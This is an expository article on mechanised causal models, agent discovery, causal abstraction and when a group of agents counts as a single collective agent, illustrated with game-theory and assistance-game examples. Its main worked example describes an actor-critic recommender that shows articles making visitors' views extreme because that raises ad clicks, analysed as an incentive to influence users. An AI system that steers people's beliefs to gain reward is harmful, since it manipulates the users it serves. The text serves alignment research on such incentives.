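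Suppose we observe that a worker went to university and ask for that worker's expected utility. The observation rules out the equilibrium in which nobody goes, but the expected utility could still be 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. An analyst can then ask what holds in every equilibrium, give the highest and lowest values, or assign a probability to each equilibrium.

A model may also have no solution. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) shows that this can happen when agents forget what they did or knew earlier and can randomise only separately at each decision. Letting an agent randomise once over whole policies is one way to avoid this. If no cycle of strategic relevance connects any one agent's own decisions, at least one Nash equilibrium exists. Cycles between different agents don't prevent an equilibrium from existing, but they can produce several.

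### Battle of the sexes

Jørgensen and colleagues use the game battle of the sexes to show how a mechanised model handles a cycle. Two players each choose between the opera and a football match. Both would rather be together than apart, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. In each cell of the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 chooses opera | Player 2 chooses football |
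|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The model's four mechanism variables are the two payoff tables and the two decision rules. Each rule is a single number, the probability of choosing the opera, written p for player 1 and q for player 2. Arrows run from each player's payoffs to that player's rule, and between the two rules in both directions. No arrow runs from player 2's payoffs to player 1's rule, because those payoffs matter to player 1 only for predicting what player 2 will do. If q is fixed, a change in player 2's payoffs gives player 1 no reason to change p.

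Player 1 expects 2q from the opera and 1 − q from football, and so prefers the opera if q is above 1/3. Player 2 expects p from the opera and 2(1 − p) from football, and so prefers the opera if p is above 2/3. Three pairs of rules are best responses to each other:

- Both players always choose the opera (p = 1, q = 1).
- Both always choose football (p = 0, q = 0).
- Player 1 chooses the opera with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Both are then indifferent, so neither gains by changing.

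In the mixed equilibrium, the players end up together only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. Both would do better in either of the other equilibria, where even the less favoured player gets 1. Best response alone doesn't determine which of the three equilibria they play, and this can be true even when the players want exactly the same thing.

Now suppose that player 1 values an evening together at the opera at 4 instead of 2. The two equilibria in which neither player randomises remain. In the mixed equilibrium, player 2 must keep player 1 indifferent, which now requires 4q = 1 − q, so q falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Player 2's payoffs haven't changed, so p stays at 2/3. Changing player 1's payoff therefore changes only player 2's decision rule in this equilibrium.

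A different change can alter both players' decision rules. Suppose that both players always choose football, and player 1 then comes to dislike it so much that going there together is worth −1 to them. The opera is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so p rises from 0 to 1. Player 2 still likes football best but would rather go to the opera with player 1 than to football alone, so q also rises from 0 to 1.

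| Player 1's payoff when both choose opera / football | Equilibria (p, q) |
|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (2/3, 1/3) |
| 4 / 1 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (2/3, 1/5) |
| 2 / −1 | (1, 1) |

The mixed equilibrium also shows why Hammond and colleagues use relations. Jørgensen and colleagues replace them with functions, which return exactly one rule in each context. When p is 2/3, every q is a best response for player 2, but the original mixed equilibrium is a solution only if player 2's function returns 1/3. That function doesn't depend on player 1's payoffs, so it would still return 1/3 after player 1's payoff rose to 4, when the mixed equilibrium requires q to be 1/5. A mixed equilibrium can therefore be a solution before the change or after it, but not both. A relation permits every best response, so the mixed equilibrium is a solution in both cases.

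### Direct and joint adaptation

Kenton and colleagues' procedure tests for an arrow from one mechanism to another by varying the first, fixing all the rest, and checking whether the second changes. In battle of the sexes, an experimenter could fix player 2's rule at q = 0.3. Player 1 then expects 0.6 from the opera and 0.7 from football, and chooses football. If the experimenter raises player 1's payoff at the opera from 2 to 4, player 1 expects 1.2 from the opera and switches to it, so she draws an arrow from player 1's payoffs to player 1's rule. If she instead fixes player 1's rule and makes the same change, player 2 has no reason to respond, so she draws no arrow from player 1's payoffs to player 2's rule.

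These results correctly identify which player the payoff belongs to. Watching the players adapt freely could mislead an observer. In the mixed equilibrium, changing player 1's payoff changes only player 2's rule, so the observer might conclude that the payoff belongs to player 2.

But fixing the other rules also hides effects we need to know about to predict how a group will respond to a change in its circumstances. If an experimenter fixes Bob's rule and raises the doctor's fee, Alice's rule doesn't change, so the test correctly shows no direct dependence. If the experimenter leaves Bob free to respond, Alice poisons the tree. In the other game, if player 1's rule is fixed at football, making player 1 dislike football has no effect on player 2. When both players are free to adapt, they both switch to the opera.

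An analyst can calculate joint effects from a complete model by solving for all the free rules together. The arrows alone aren't enough, because they show which rules depend on which mechanisms but not how. Even a complete model may give several answers. For instance, after player 1's payoff rises to 4, a pair who had always gone to football might stay there or move to the opera. The model permits both because it doesn't include their history.

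The discovery procedure assumes that the model has a unique solution. This assumption holds when only one decision rule can adapt and its agent breaks ties in a fixed order. When two or more rules can adapt, many games violate it. Two runs of the same experiment might then end at different equilibria, and an experimenter who had changed something irrelevant between them could wrongly conclude that the change caused the difference. If the agents' learning converges, she could repeat each condition many times and compare the full range of outcomes.

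### Strategies without equilibria

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects causality and strategy without using utilities. It translates a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure, a graph in which each node is a state of the world and each arrow represents the actions that the agents take together in that state. An agent's choice of action corresponds to an intervention on that agent's variable in the causal model.

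Their example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant, and they treat all three as agents. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted. The detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and the car doesn't crash. In the translated game, the driver and the detector act first, then the assistant. Each has two possible actions, so there are thirteen states: one at the start, four after the first moves and eight after the assistant's move.

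Kerkhove and colleagues prove that, under a standard definition of causation, a group's actions caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have led to the opposite outcome while everyone else behaved as the causal model prescribes. For example, the detector's signal was a cause of the car not crashing. If the detector had not signaled, the assistant wouldn't have braked, the driver would still have been distracted, and the car would have crashed.

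This approach considers what a group could bring about and assumes nothing about what its members want. It therefore applies to groups from the start and avoids having to choose among equilibria, but it doesn't predict which available strategy a group would use. It also covers only causal models without cycles, so it doesn't represent decision rules that adapt to one another.

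## What does it mean for a group to have a decision of its own?

An analyst with a complete model can predict how a group will respond to a change by solving for all of its members' decision rules together. Some groups respond exactly as a single agent would, with a goal that none of the members has, so the analyst can take a shortcut and treat the group as that agent. One example is the actor-critic learner, a reinforcement learning design that combines an actor, which picks actions, with a critic, which scores each action by predicting how much reward it will bring.

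Suppose an actor-critic learner chooses which of two articles to show each visitor to a website. One article leaves the visitor with moderate views and the other with extreme views, and those views affect whether she clicks on an advertisement. A click is the reward. The critic scores each article by trying to predict clicks accurately, and it gains nothing by causing them. The actor shows the article with the higher score. If visitors with extreme views click more often, the critic will give a higher score to the article that makes views extreme, and the actor will show it. The pair seems to be pursuing clicks by changing people's views, although neither component has that goal.

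### Three diagrams of one system

Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic learner that acts only once. The actor's decision is the action A, which affects the state S (here, the visitor's views), and S affects the reward R. The critic's decision Q is a list of scores, one for each action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the score of the action it picks. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which falls as that score gets further from the actual reward.

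The actor's decision rule adapts to the critic's, so an arrow runs between their mechanism variables. The diagram has no arrow from Q to A, because the actor doesn't read the scores before acting. An arrow also runs from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule, because the right scores depend on how the articles affect people's views. No arrow runs from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule, because changes in the articles' effects reach the actor only through the critic. If an experimenter fixes the scores and changes those effects, the actor has no reason to respond. The discovery procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities.

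Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues gave a rule for diagrams with one agent: the agent has an incentive to influence a variable as a means to its goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned in 2019 whether this kind of analysis was reliable, using the actor-critic learner as his problem case. In practice this system tries to influence both the state and the reward, so Kenton and colleagues reject the conclusion that it tries to influence neither. That conclusion follows from drawing the actor's action as an ordinary variable and the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable because the actor only follows the critic's scores. The path from the critic's decision to its utility is then Q → Y → W, which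 includes neither the state nor the reward, so the rule implies that the system isn't trying to influence them.

The two-agent diagram avoids the mistake, but the rule for single agents doesn't apply to it. If we apply the rule to each agent separately anyway, we find no incentive for either to influence the state, because the actor's path is just A → Y. Kenton and colleagues conclude that diagrams with several agents need a new concept of incentives that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic.

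They also draw a coarser diagram with only three variables, A → S → R. It has one agent, which chooses the action A and whose utility is the reward R. The state S lies on the path from A to R, so the rule now gives the expected answer.

| Diagram | Agents | Incentive to influence the state |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Actor (wants a high score) and critic (wants accurate scores) | None for either agent separately; the rule doesn't cover the pair |
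| Mistaken | Critic only | None |
| Coarse | One agent that wants reward | Yes |

The mistaken one-agent diagram leaves out the actor's adaptation to the critic, and the coarse one leaves out the critic altogether. Kenton and colleagues say the coarse diagram is accurate but, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, don't argue for this. To justify that claim, we need a criterion for when a simplified causal model is correct.

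### When a simpler causal model is accurate

The theory of causal abstraction provides such a criterion. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses the example of a gas. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but we can work out what happens when we heat it by reasoning about temperature and pressure instead of individual molecules.

A simplified model can fail if it combines variables that have different effects. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this with diets that changed it. Some experiments found that more cholesterol raised the risk, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that the results conflicted because the total combines two types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount,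 one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite results, so a model that contains only the total can't predict what raising it will do.

Their criterion compares two ways of predicting the effect of an intervention, which Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe in *Abstracting Causal Models*. The first is to intervene in the detailed model, work out what happens and summarise the result in the simple model's terms. The second is to translate the intervention into the simple model's terms and work out what happens there. If both give the same probabilities for every intervention under consideration, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes the same check for cognitive neuroscience, where researchers commonly treat whole brain networks as causes.

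In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to persuade 99 voters. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group is equally likely to vote yes after seeing the same advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the simple model has one for each group's total and another for which side wins. The simple model correctly predicts the effect of running an advertisement. It can also represent an intervention that sets all 33 votes in a group, because that fixes the group's total, but not one that makes voter 3 vote yes, because the total would still depend on the other 32 members.

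Modellers have to choose the set of interventions carefully, because if it is too small, almost any simple model will pass. Beckers and Halpern describe two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other because the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. They therefore propose a series of stricter definitions. One, strong abstraction, requires every possible intervention on the simple model to correspond to some intervention on the detailed one.

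A simple model can also leave variables out. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if nobody intervenes on a variable in a model without loops, a modeller can drop it without changing the predictions for the other variables. The remaining functions and noise terms absorb its effects. The coarse actor-critic diagram drops the critic in a similar way, but the critic is an agent, and these definitions don't cover agents.

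### Mechanised abstraction

Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to mechanised models, in which agents adapt their decision rules. They connect a detailed model to a simple one in three ways:

- A variable alignment matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model. A detailed variable can't belong to two simple ones, but it may belong to none. In the coarse actor-critic model, the action, state and reward each match the variable of the same name, and nothing matches the critic's scores or the two utilities.
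- Value mappings, written τ, translate the values of the detailed variables. In the voting example, a value mapping adds up the 33 votes in a group. In the actor-critic example, the values stay the same.
- Intervention mappings, written ω, translate changes to the detailed model's mechanisms into changes to the simple model's mechanisms. Some changes may have no translation, like the intervention on voter 3.

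The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if the following equation holds for every mechanism intervention m that the mappings can translate:

P(τ(V); m) = P*(V*; ω(m))

V and V* are the object-level variables of the detailed and simple models, and P and P* are the probabilities those models give. If we change some mechanisms in the detailed model, let the decision rules settle and then translate the outcome, we must get the same probabilities as if we had translated the change first and then let the simple model's rules settle. Making no change also counts as an intervention, so the simple model must correctly predict the group's ordinary behaviour too.

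Here every decision rule that the intervention doesn't set can adapt, so the comparison includes a change's effect on the actor even if the change affects the actor only through the critic. By contrast, when testing for an arrow between two mechanisms, the experimenter fixes all the others.

A game with several equilibria has several solutions, so each side of the equation is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must match. For example, battle of the sexes has three equilibria. A model that treats the couple as a single agent that always chooses the opera describes only one of them, so it isn't a mechanised abstraction.

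Decision rules that depend on each other form loops in a causal model. Rubenstein and colleagues show one way such loops can arise. In a process that unfolds over time, each step depends only on earlier steps, so there are no loops. But for certain linear processes that settle down, a model of the final values correctly predicts the effects of lasting interventions, and this model can contain loops. A mechanised model likewise describes the rules the agents end up with and leaves out how they reached them.

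Rubenstein and colleagues also require that adding an intervention in the detailed model never means undoing one in the simple model. Suppose the simple model keeps only the sum of two variables, the first of which is normally 1. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and then also setting the first to 0 makes the sum 0. These interventions are compatible in the detailed model, but in the simple model we would have to fix the sum at 1 and then change it to 0. Jørgensen and colleagues' mappings avoid this problem because they translate an intervention only if it sets every detailed mechanism that matches a given mechanism in the simple model.

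Jørgensen and colleagues put no other restrictions on the intervention mappings, and think any further ones should depend on the application. Beckers and Halpern argue that a freely chosen translation of interventions can hide essential differences between models, so in their stricter definition, the translation of values determines the translation of interventions.

In a strong mechanised abstraction, the intervention mappings must also cover every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms. This matters because calling something an agent is a claim about how it would behave in every context. If no change to the real group could produce some of those contexts, part of the claim would be untestable.

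### Finding an agent in the simpler model

A simple model that satisfies the equation may still contain no agents, so we check whether one of its variables is an agent relative to some utility and rationality relation, as we would in the detailed model.

A constant utility would make any variable an agent there too, so the agent should also be non-trivial. Formally, a variable S is a non-trivial agent if it is an agent and there are two contexts, c and c′, for which

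P(S | parents of S; c) ≠ P(S | parents of S; c′).

The agent adopts a decision rule in each context and follows it there. The comparison keeps the agent's observations fixed, because reacting to a new observation isn't the same as adopting a new rule. For example, a customer who always buys gadgets that are worth more to her than they cost will buy at a price of 6 and may refuse at 10 without changing her decision rule.

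A group is a collective agent if a single agent in a mechanised abstraction correctly models its joint behaviour. That agent's utility need not be the utility of any member of the group.

### The actor and critic in numbers

We can now check whether the coarse actor-critic diagram meets this standard. Suppose that article 0 makes a visitor's views extreme with probability 0.2 and article 1 does so with probability 0.8. Visitors with moderate views (state 0) click with probability 0.1, and visitors with extreme views (state 1) click with probability 0.9. The probability of a click is then:

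- 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for article 0
- 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 for article 1

The critic uses these probabilities as its scores. If a click has probability p and the critic's score is y, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − y)². The score affects only the second term, which is smallest when y = p. The actor compares 0.26 with 0.74 and shows article 1.

Suppose the click probabilities swap, so that visitors with moderate views click with probability 0.9 and those with extreme views with probability 0.1. The scores become 0.74 and 0.26, and the actor shows article 0. A single agent that maximised clicks would make the same choice as the actor in both cases, because it would compare the same two numbers.

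This is true for any probabilities. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that articles 0 and 1 make views extreme, and let r₀ and r₁ be the click probabilities for moderate and extreme views. The difference between the two scores is

score of article 1 − score of article 0 = (s₁ − s₀)(r₁ − r₀).

The actor and an agent that maximises clicks both show article 1 if the difference is positive and article 0 if it is negative. In both of Jørgensen and colleagues' models, article 1 is also shown when the difference is zero, so the choices match in that case too.

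The equation requires the whole outcome to match, not just the choice of article. In the original case, both models give a probability of 0.72 that the visitor's views become extreme and she clicks, 0.08 that they become extreme and she doesn't, 0.02 that her views are moderate and she clicks, and 0.18 that they are moderate and she doesn't. The coarse model keeps the mechanisms for views and clicks unchanged, so once the actions match, the probabilities for views and clicks match too.

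Other simple models fit the pair's ordinary behaviour equally well. We might suppose that the pair wants visitors to have extreme views, or that it always shows article 1. The latter is what the mistaken diagram predicts if the actor's rule is an ordinary mechanism that doesn't adapt. Interventions distinguish these models:

| Change | The pair shows | An agent that wants clicks | An agent that wants extreme views | A fixed rule |
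|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Click probabilities swap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Articles' effects swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both swap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The critic's own goal doesn't predict the pair's behaviour either. In the original case, its expected squared error is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924 whichever article the actor shows, so its goal favours neither. In other cases, its goal conflicts with getting clicks. Suppose article 0 always leaves visitors' views moderate, article 1 always makes them extreme, and the click probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. Clicks are much easier to predict for visitors with moderate views, so the critic's expected squared error would be 0.0475 for article 0 and 0.25 for article 1. But the scores are 0.05 and 0.5, so the actor shows article 1.

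Proposition 17 in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper states the general result that the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one, and that the coarse model's action is an agent that plays best responses with reward as its utility. The abstraction is strong because the mappings leave every value unchanged, so every setting of the coarse model's mechanisms has a counterpart in the detailed model. To prove consistency, Jørgensen and colleagues solve both models for arbitrary probabilities and show that the actions match. The detailed model has only one solution because its mechanisms don't form a loop. The mechanisms for the state and the reward determine the scores, which determine the action. The agent is non-trivial because swapping the click probabilities changes which article it shows.

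The actor isn't an agent relative to reward in the detailed model. If we fix the scores at 0.26 and 0.74 and swap the click probabilities, the actor keeps showing article 1, although article 0 would now get more clicks. The critic meets the definition relative to reward only trivially. While the actor's rule is fixed, the scores can't affect clicks, so every list of scores does equally well. In the coarse model there is no critic to fix, and the action adapts to whichever article gets more clicks.

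A group therefore has a decision of its own in a coarse model when that model gives the group a decision node and correctly predicts what happens under every intervention that the mappings can translate. The actor-critic learner meets this condition, so the detailed model has two agents, the coarse model has one, and both are correct. This also solves the puzzle about incentives, because Everitt and colleagues' rule for single-agent models applies to the coarse model and shows that the pair has an incentive to influence visitors' views.

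### What the coarse model cannot predict

The mappings don't translate interventions on the critic, because the coarse model has no variable for its scores. If a developer wanted to stop the learner from making people's views extreme, she could subtract a penalty of 0.5 from the critic's score for article 1, reducing it from 0.74 to 0.24. The actor would then show article 0, which has a score of 0.26. An agent maximizing clicks would still show article 1, because the articles and visitors haven't changed. The developer therefore needs the two-agent model to predict what her penalty will do. This is consistent with Proposition 17, which covers only cases where the critic is free to adapt.

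Proposition 17 also depends on an assumption about the critic, whose utility depends only on the score of the action the actor takes. Suppose that in the original case the critic gives article 0 the correct score of 0.26 and article 1 a score of 0. The actor then shows article 0. The critic's score for that article is as accurate as possible, and neither the actor nor the critic can do better by changing only its own rule. This is a Nash equilibrium in which only 26% of visitors click, although 74% would click if the actor showed article 1.

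Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming that the critic scores both actions correctly, whatever the actor does. If the detailed model permitted every best response, it would have solutions in which the pair gets fewer clicks than it could, and the coarse model would have no matching solutions. The assumption is reasonable for a learner that keeps trying both articles, because the critic is then penalised for a wrong score on either one. But a learner that stops experimenting too early may never discover that article 1 is better, and modelling it as a single agent that maximises clicks would then give the wrong prediction.

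### Dropping members and merging them

The coarse model represents the pair by dropping the critic. Its decision node matches only the actor's action, and the critic's influence remains in how that action responds to circumstances. We could equally describe the critic as the part of the system that makes the actor respond to reward.

In other cases, the simple model merges the members. The alignment matches one decision node with several members' decisions, and the value mapping summarises what they do together. A summary such as an average works only if it keeps everything that matters for the outcome. Rubenstein and colleagues consider linear models without agents, in which several causes affect several outcomes. They prove that a model of the averages is exact if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes and each intervention sets all the causes, all the outcomes or both.

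Suppose two workers make two products. An hour of the first worker's time adds 2 units of one product and 1 of the other, while an hour of the second worker's time adds 1 and 2. Each hour adds 3 units in total, so average output depends only on the average number of hours worked. If the second worker added only 1 unit an hour in total, the effect of an extra hour would depend on who worked it, and average hours would mislead us as total cholesterol does.

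With agents, the summary also has to work after everyone has adapted. If we treat the citizens of a country as one decision-maker, a tax that changes some citizens' preferences must translate into a change in the country's preferences, and the country's new best response must match what its citizens actually decide. Jørgensen and colleagues test this in a simulation of countries that vote on pollution levels, where they measure how far the country's best response is from its citizens' decisions instead of requiring an exact match. They also prove that, under certain conditions, members whose own rules never adapt cannot form a non-trivial agent.

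## Do agents that share a goal count as one agent?

The actor and the critic have different utilities, yet a model with a single agent predicts what they do together. Conversely, agents with the same utility may not form one agent, because they may know different things or fail to coordinate. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an error that their discovery procedure merges such agents into one. By Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion, two agents with the same utility can fail to be a collective agent.

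### The human and the robot

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who share a utility that depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot can learn about them only by watching the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In Kenton and colleagues' version, the human and the robot each make two decisions.

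A game in which each agent makes one decision is enough to show the problem. Suppose Clara is equally likely to want tea or coffee but can't speak to her robot. She puts either a cup or a mug on the table, and the robot sees which it is and makes a drink. Both get a utility of 1 if the robot makes the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. They can succeed every time if she puts out a cup for tea and a mug for coffee and the robot interprets them that way, or if they both use the opposite code.

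To find the agents, an experimenter reverses the utility, so that both players score 1 when Clara gets the drink she doesn't want. Clara swaps her signals when the robot's rule is held fixed, and the robot swaps the drinks when Clara's rule is held fixed. Terminal arrows therefore run from the utility's mechanism to both decision rules, and the procedure returns a diagram in which one agent both sets the table and makes the drink.

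Kenton and colleagues believe that the procedure finds the right arrows in an assistance game and goes wrong only when it groups the decisions into agents. Their correctness theorem assumes that no two agents share a utility, but the agents in an assistance game do.

The merged agent knows Clara's taste when it sets the table but has forgotten it by the time it makes the drink, so it has to infer her taste from its own signal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on memory might separate agents that share a utility. An agent has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done. Sufficient recall is weaker, requiring only that the arrows between the agent's own decision rules form no loop.

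The merged agent doesn't have sufficient recall, because Clara's best rule for choosing signals and the robot's best rule for reading them depend on each other, forming a loop. As separate agents, Clara and the robot both have sufficient recall, because each makes only one decision.

Kenton and colleagues leave the details to future work. The condition alone can't determine which decisions belong to the same agent, because any single decision satisfies it, so we could always treat every decision as a separate agent. One option is to use the fewest agents that leave no loops within any agent. Suppose the human and the robot take turns, make two decisions each, and see and remember every move. The human's first rule then forms a loop with each of the robot's rules, and her second rule forms one with the robot's second rule. The only way to avoid loops within two agents is to assign the human's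 decisions to one and the robot's to the other, which is correct.

But sufficient recall depends on what is known at each decision, and this is not always enough to tell how many agents there are. If the robot could see Clara's taste, it would make the right drink whatever she put on the table, so the loop would disappear and the procedure would merge Clara and the robot again. This would do little harm, because a single agent would serve the same drink. Requiring sufficient recall could also split one forgetful person into two agents.

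### Two players with the same payoff

Jørgensen and colleagues show that merging can give wrong predictions even if nobody has private information. In their example, two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time, without randomising, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both players choose 1, neither can do better. If both choose 0, their payoff is 1, and either player would reduce it to 0 by switching alone. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and two players who best respond to each other can settle on either. A single agent that controlled both actions would choose 1 for both.

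Jørgensen and colleagues test for collective agency by building a coarse model with one decision node for both agents' choices and the same payoffs. The detailed model has two solutions and the coarse model has one, so the coarse model isn't a mechanised abstraction and the two agents aren't a collective agent.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge these players too, because both rules respond to the same payoff. Someone using the merged diagram would predict a payoff of 2 but might find the players stuck at 1. The suggested repair would separate them, because each player's best choice depends on the other's rule and the two rules form a loop.

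Whether the pair counts as one agent also depends on which payoffs the model has to cover. Suppose the payoff is the number of players who choose 1. Each player then does best to choose 1 whatever the other does, so they behave as a single agent would. If a modeller only needed to predict behaviour under payoffs like these, she could leave other payoffs out of the intervention mapping and treat the pair as a collective agent. But this wouldn't be a strong mechanised abstraction, because the coarse model would still allow payoffs that no translated intervention produces.

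### First-mover rationality

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the same two players can form a collective agent if they choose in a different way. A player with first-mover rationality assumes that the others will adapt to its choice, whereas a player who plays best responses takes the others' rules as given. To predict how the others will adapt, a first mover needs a belief model, which specifies which other variables are agents and what utility each of them has. It then chooses its decision rule as follows:

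1. It takes the mechanisms of everything it doesn't believe to be an agent as given.
2. For each of its own possible rules, it considers the combinations of rules in which all the other agents play best responses.
3. It finds the combination with the highest expected utility for itself and adopts its own rule from that combination.

In the example, player 1 expects player 2 to match its choice, so it expects them to earn 1 if it chooses 0 and 2 if it chooses 1. It therefore chooses 1. Player 2 reasons the same way, so they reach the outcome a single agent would choose. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that when the players have accurate belief models, the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction and the pair is a collective agent that plays best responses.

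Each player assumes the other will follow, even though they move at the same time. This works here because they want the same outcome. If they made the same assumption in battle of the sexes, player 1 would go to the opera and player 2 to the football match, and both would get nothing.

First movers can also go wrong if someone interferes with only one of them. Suppose someone forces player 1 to choose 0. Player 2 would earn 1 by also choosing 0, but if it still believes that player 1 will adapt, it chooses 1 and they earn nothing. Player 2 would choose correctly if it updated its belief model and stopped treating player 1 as an agent. The intervention mapping in Jørgensen and colleagues' example only translates interventions that set both players' rules together, so this case doesn't count against the abstraction. But it matters for understanding what happens when one member of a group fails.

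### When two outcomes are equally good

In this example, the mappings translate every change to the payoffs, so the coarse model must be correct after each change. Suppose the payoff when both players choose 0 rises from 1 to 2. The two matched outcomes are then equally good, and a single agent would choose one of them.

Two first movers may fail to coordinate. Either action can lead to a payoff of 2 if the other player follows, so first-mover rationality lets each player choose either action. Player 1 might choose 0 while player 2 chooses 1, each expecting the other to follow, and they would get a payoff of 0. A single agent maximising the payoff would not choose this outcome, so first-mover rationality alone doesn't guarantee that the pair is a collective agent.

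The table shows all the outcomes that each kind of rationality permits. Each pair of numbers gives player 1's action and then player 2's.

| Payoffs | One agent | Two players who play best responses | Two first movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 if they choose the same action | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | Any pair |
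| 2 if they choose different actions | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | Any pair |

First movers do better than players who play best responses when one outcome is better than the other, but they can do worse when the outcomes tie. Jørgensen and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds only if the functions that pick the two players' actions break every tie compatibly and match what the single agent does.

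Kenton and colleagues' assumption that each agent breaks ties in a fixed order doesn't guarantee this. If both players choose 0 when indifferent, they succeed when they need to match but fail when they need to choose different actions. They need a shared ranking of pairs of actions, such as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). Each player finds the pairs with the highest payoff, takes the one ranked first, and carries out its own part. If the single agent in the coarse model uses the same ranking, its choice matches theirs for every set of payoffs.

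The players therefore need a common convention as well as a common goal. They might get one from an earlier agreement or from a designer who programs both. Jørgensen and colleagues note that different kinds of rationality may be especially relevant for AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters. Two identical programs that receive the same inputs and don't randomise will always choose the same action, which works when they need to match but guarantees failure when they need to choose differently. To use the shared ranking in that case, each program has to know whether it is player 1 or player 2.

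### A team as one forgetful player

Even with a convention, Clara can't always tell her robot which drink she wants. She might want tea, coffee or cocoa but still have only a cup and a mug to signal with. If each drink is equally likely, the pair can get it right at most two-thirds of the time. A single agent that knew her taste throughout would always get it right, so it would be a poor model of the pair.

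A better model is a single player with imperfect recall. We can treat a team that agrees on a plan beforehand but can't talk during the game as one player who, at each decision, knows only what the acting member knows. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* lists teams with imperfect communication among the cases that require such models. It also distinguishes forgetful players, who don't remember what they saw or chose earlier, from absent-minded players, who don't even remember whether they have already made a decision.

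In the paper's example of forgetfulness, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice. Suppose Bob wins if his coin shows the same side as hers. He must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves differ, he loses.

If Bob tosses a separate fair coin for each move, the moves agree half the time and he wins half of those games, so his chance of winning is 1/4. He can do better by tossing one coin first and using the result for both moves. He then wins half the time, and Alice can't exploit him because she doesn't know how the coin landed. If he can only randomise separately at each move, the game has no Nash equilibrium. When Alice chooses each side half the time, Bob does best to always play one side at both moves, but then Alice does best to choose the other side.

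Now suppose two team-mates make Bob's moves, one each, and share his utility. If they and Alice all toss separate fair coins, nobody can gain by changing only their own rule. A team-mate who switches to heads still matches the other team-mate half the time, and still wins half of those games. These three decision rules are therefore a Nash equilibrium when two team-mates make the moves but not when Bob makes both, because Bob can change both rules at once.

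The team-mates' separate coin tosses also form a team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. In this equilibrium, team members who have the same payoff but can't coordinate their randomising choose the strategies that guarantee them the highest payoff against an opponent who wants them to do badly. If the team-mates choose heads with probabilities a and b, they win with probability ab when Alice chooses heads and (1 − a)(1 − b) when she chooses tails. The smaller of these is at most 1/4, which it reaches when a and b are both 1/2. If they tossed one coin together, they could guarantee 1/2.

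A later paper, *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, describes the team as a single agent controlling several resources that can't communicate, and suggests applications in security. It notes that a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends the existence result to some games with infinitely many strategies.

An example of absent-mindedness is a driver who passes two motorway exits and can't tell them apart. She gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If she continues with probability c at each exit, her expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², which peaks at 4/3 when c = 2/3. Without randomising, she has to do the same thing at both exits, so she can never leave at the second and gets at most 1. Two team members who have to follow the same instructions without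 knowing which of them goes first are in the same position.

According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a single player with perfect recall never gains by randomising, but one with imperfect recall may need to. The paper also notes that solving games between two players with opposed interests becomes NP-hard once one of them has imperfect recall, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving all such games. Treating a team as one player therefore reduces the number of players but can still leave a very hard problem.

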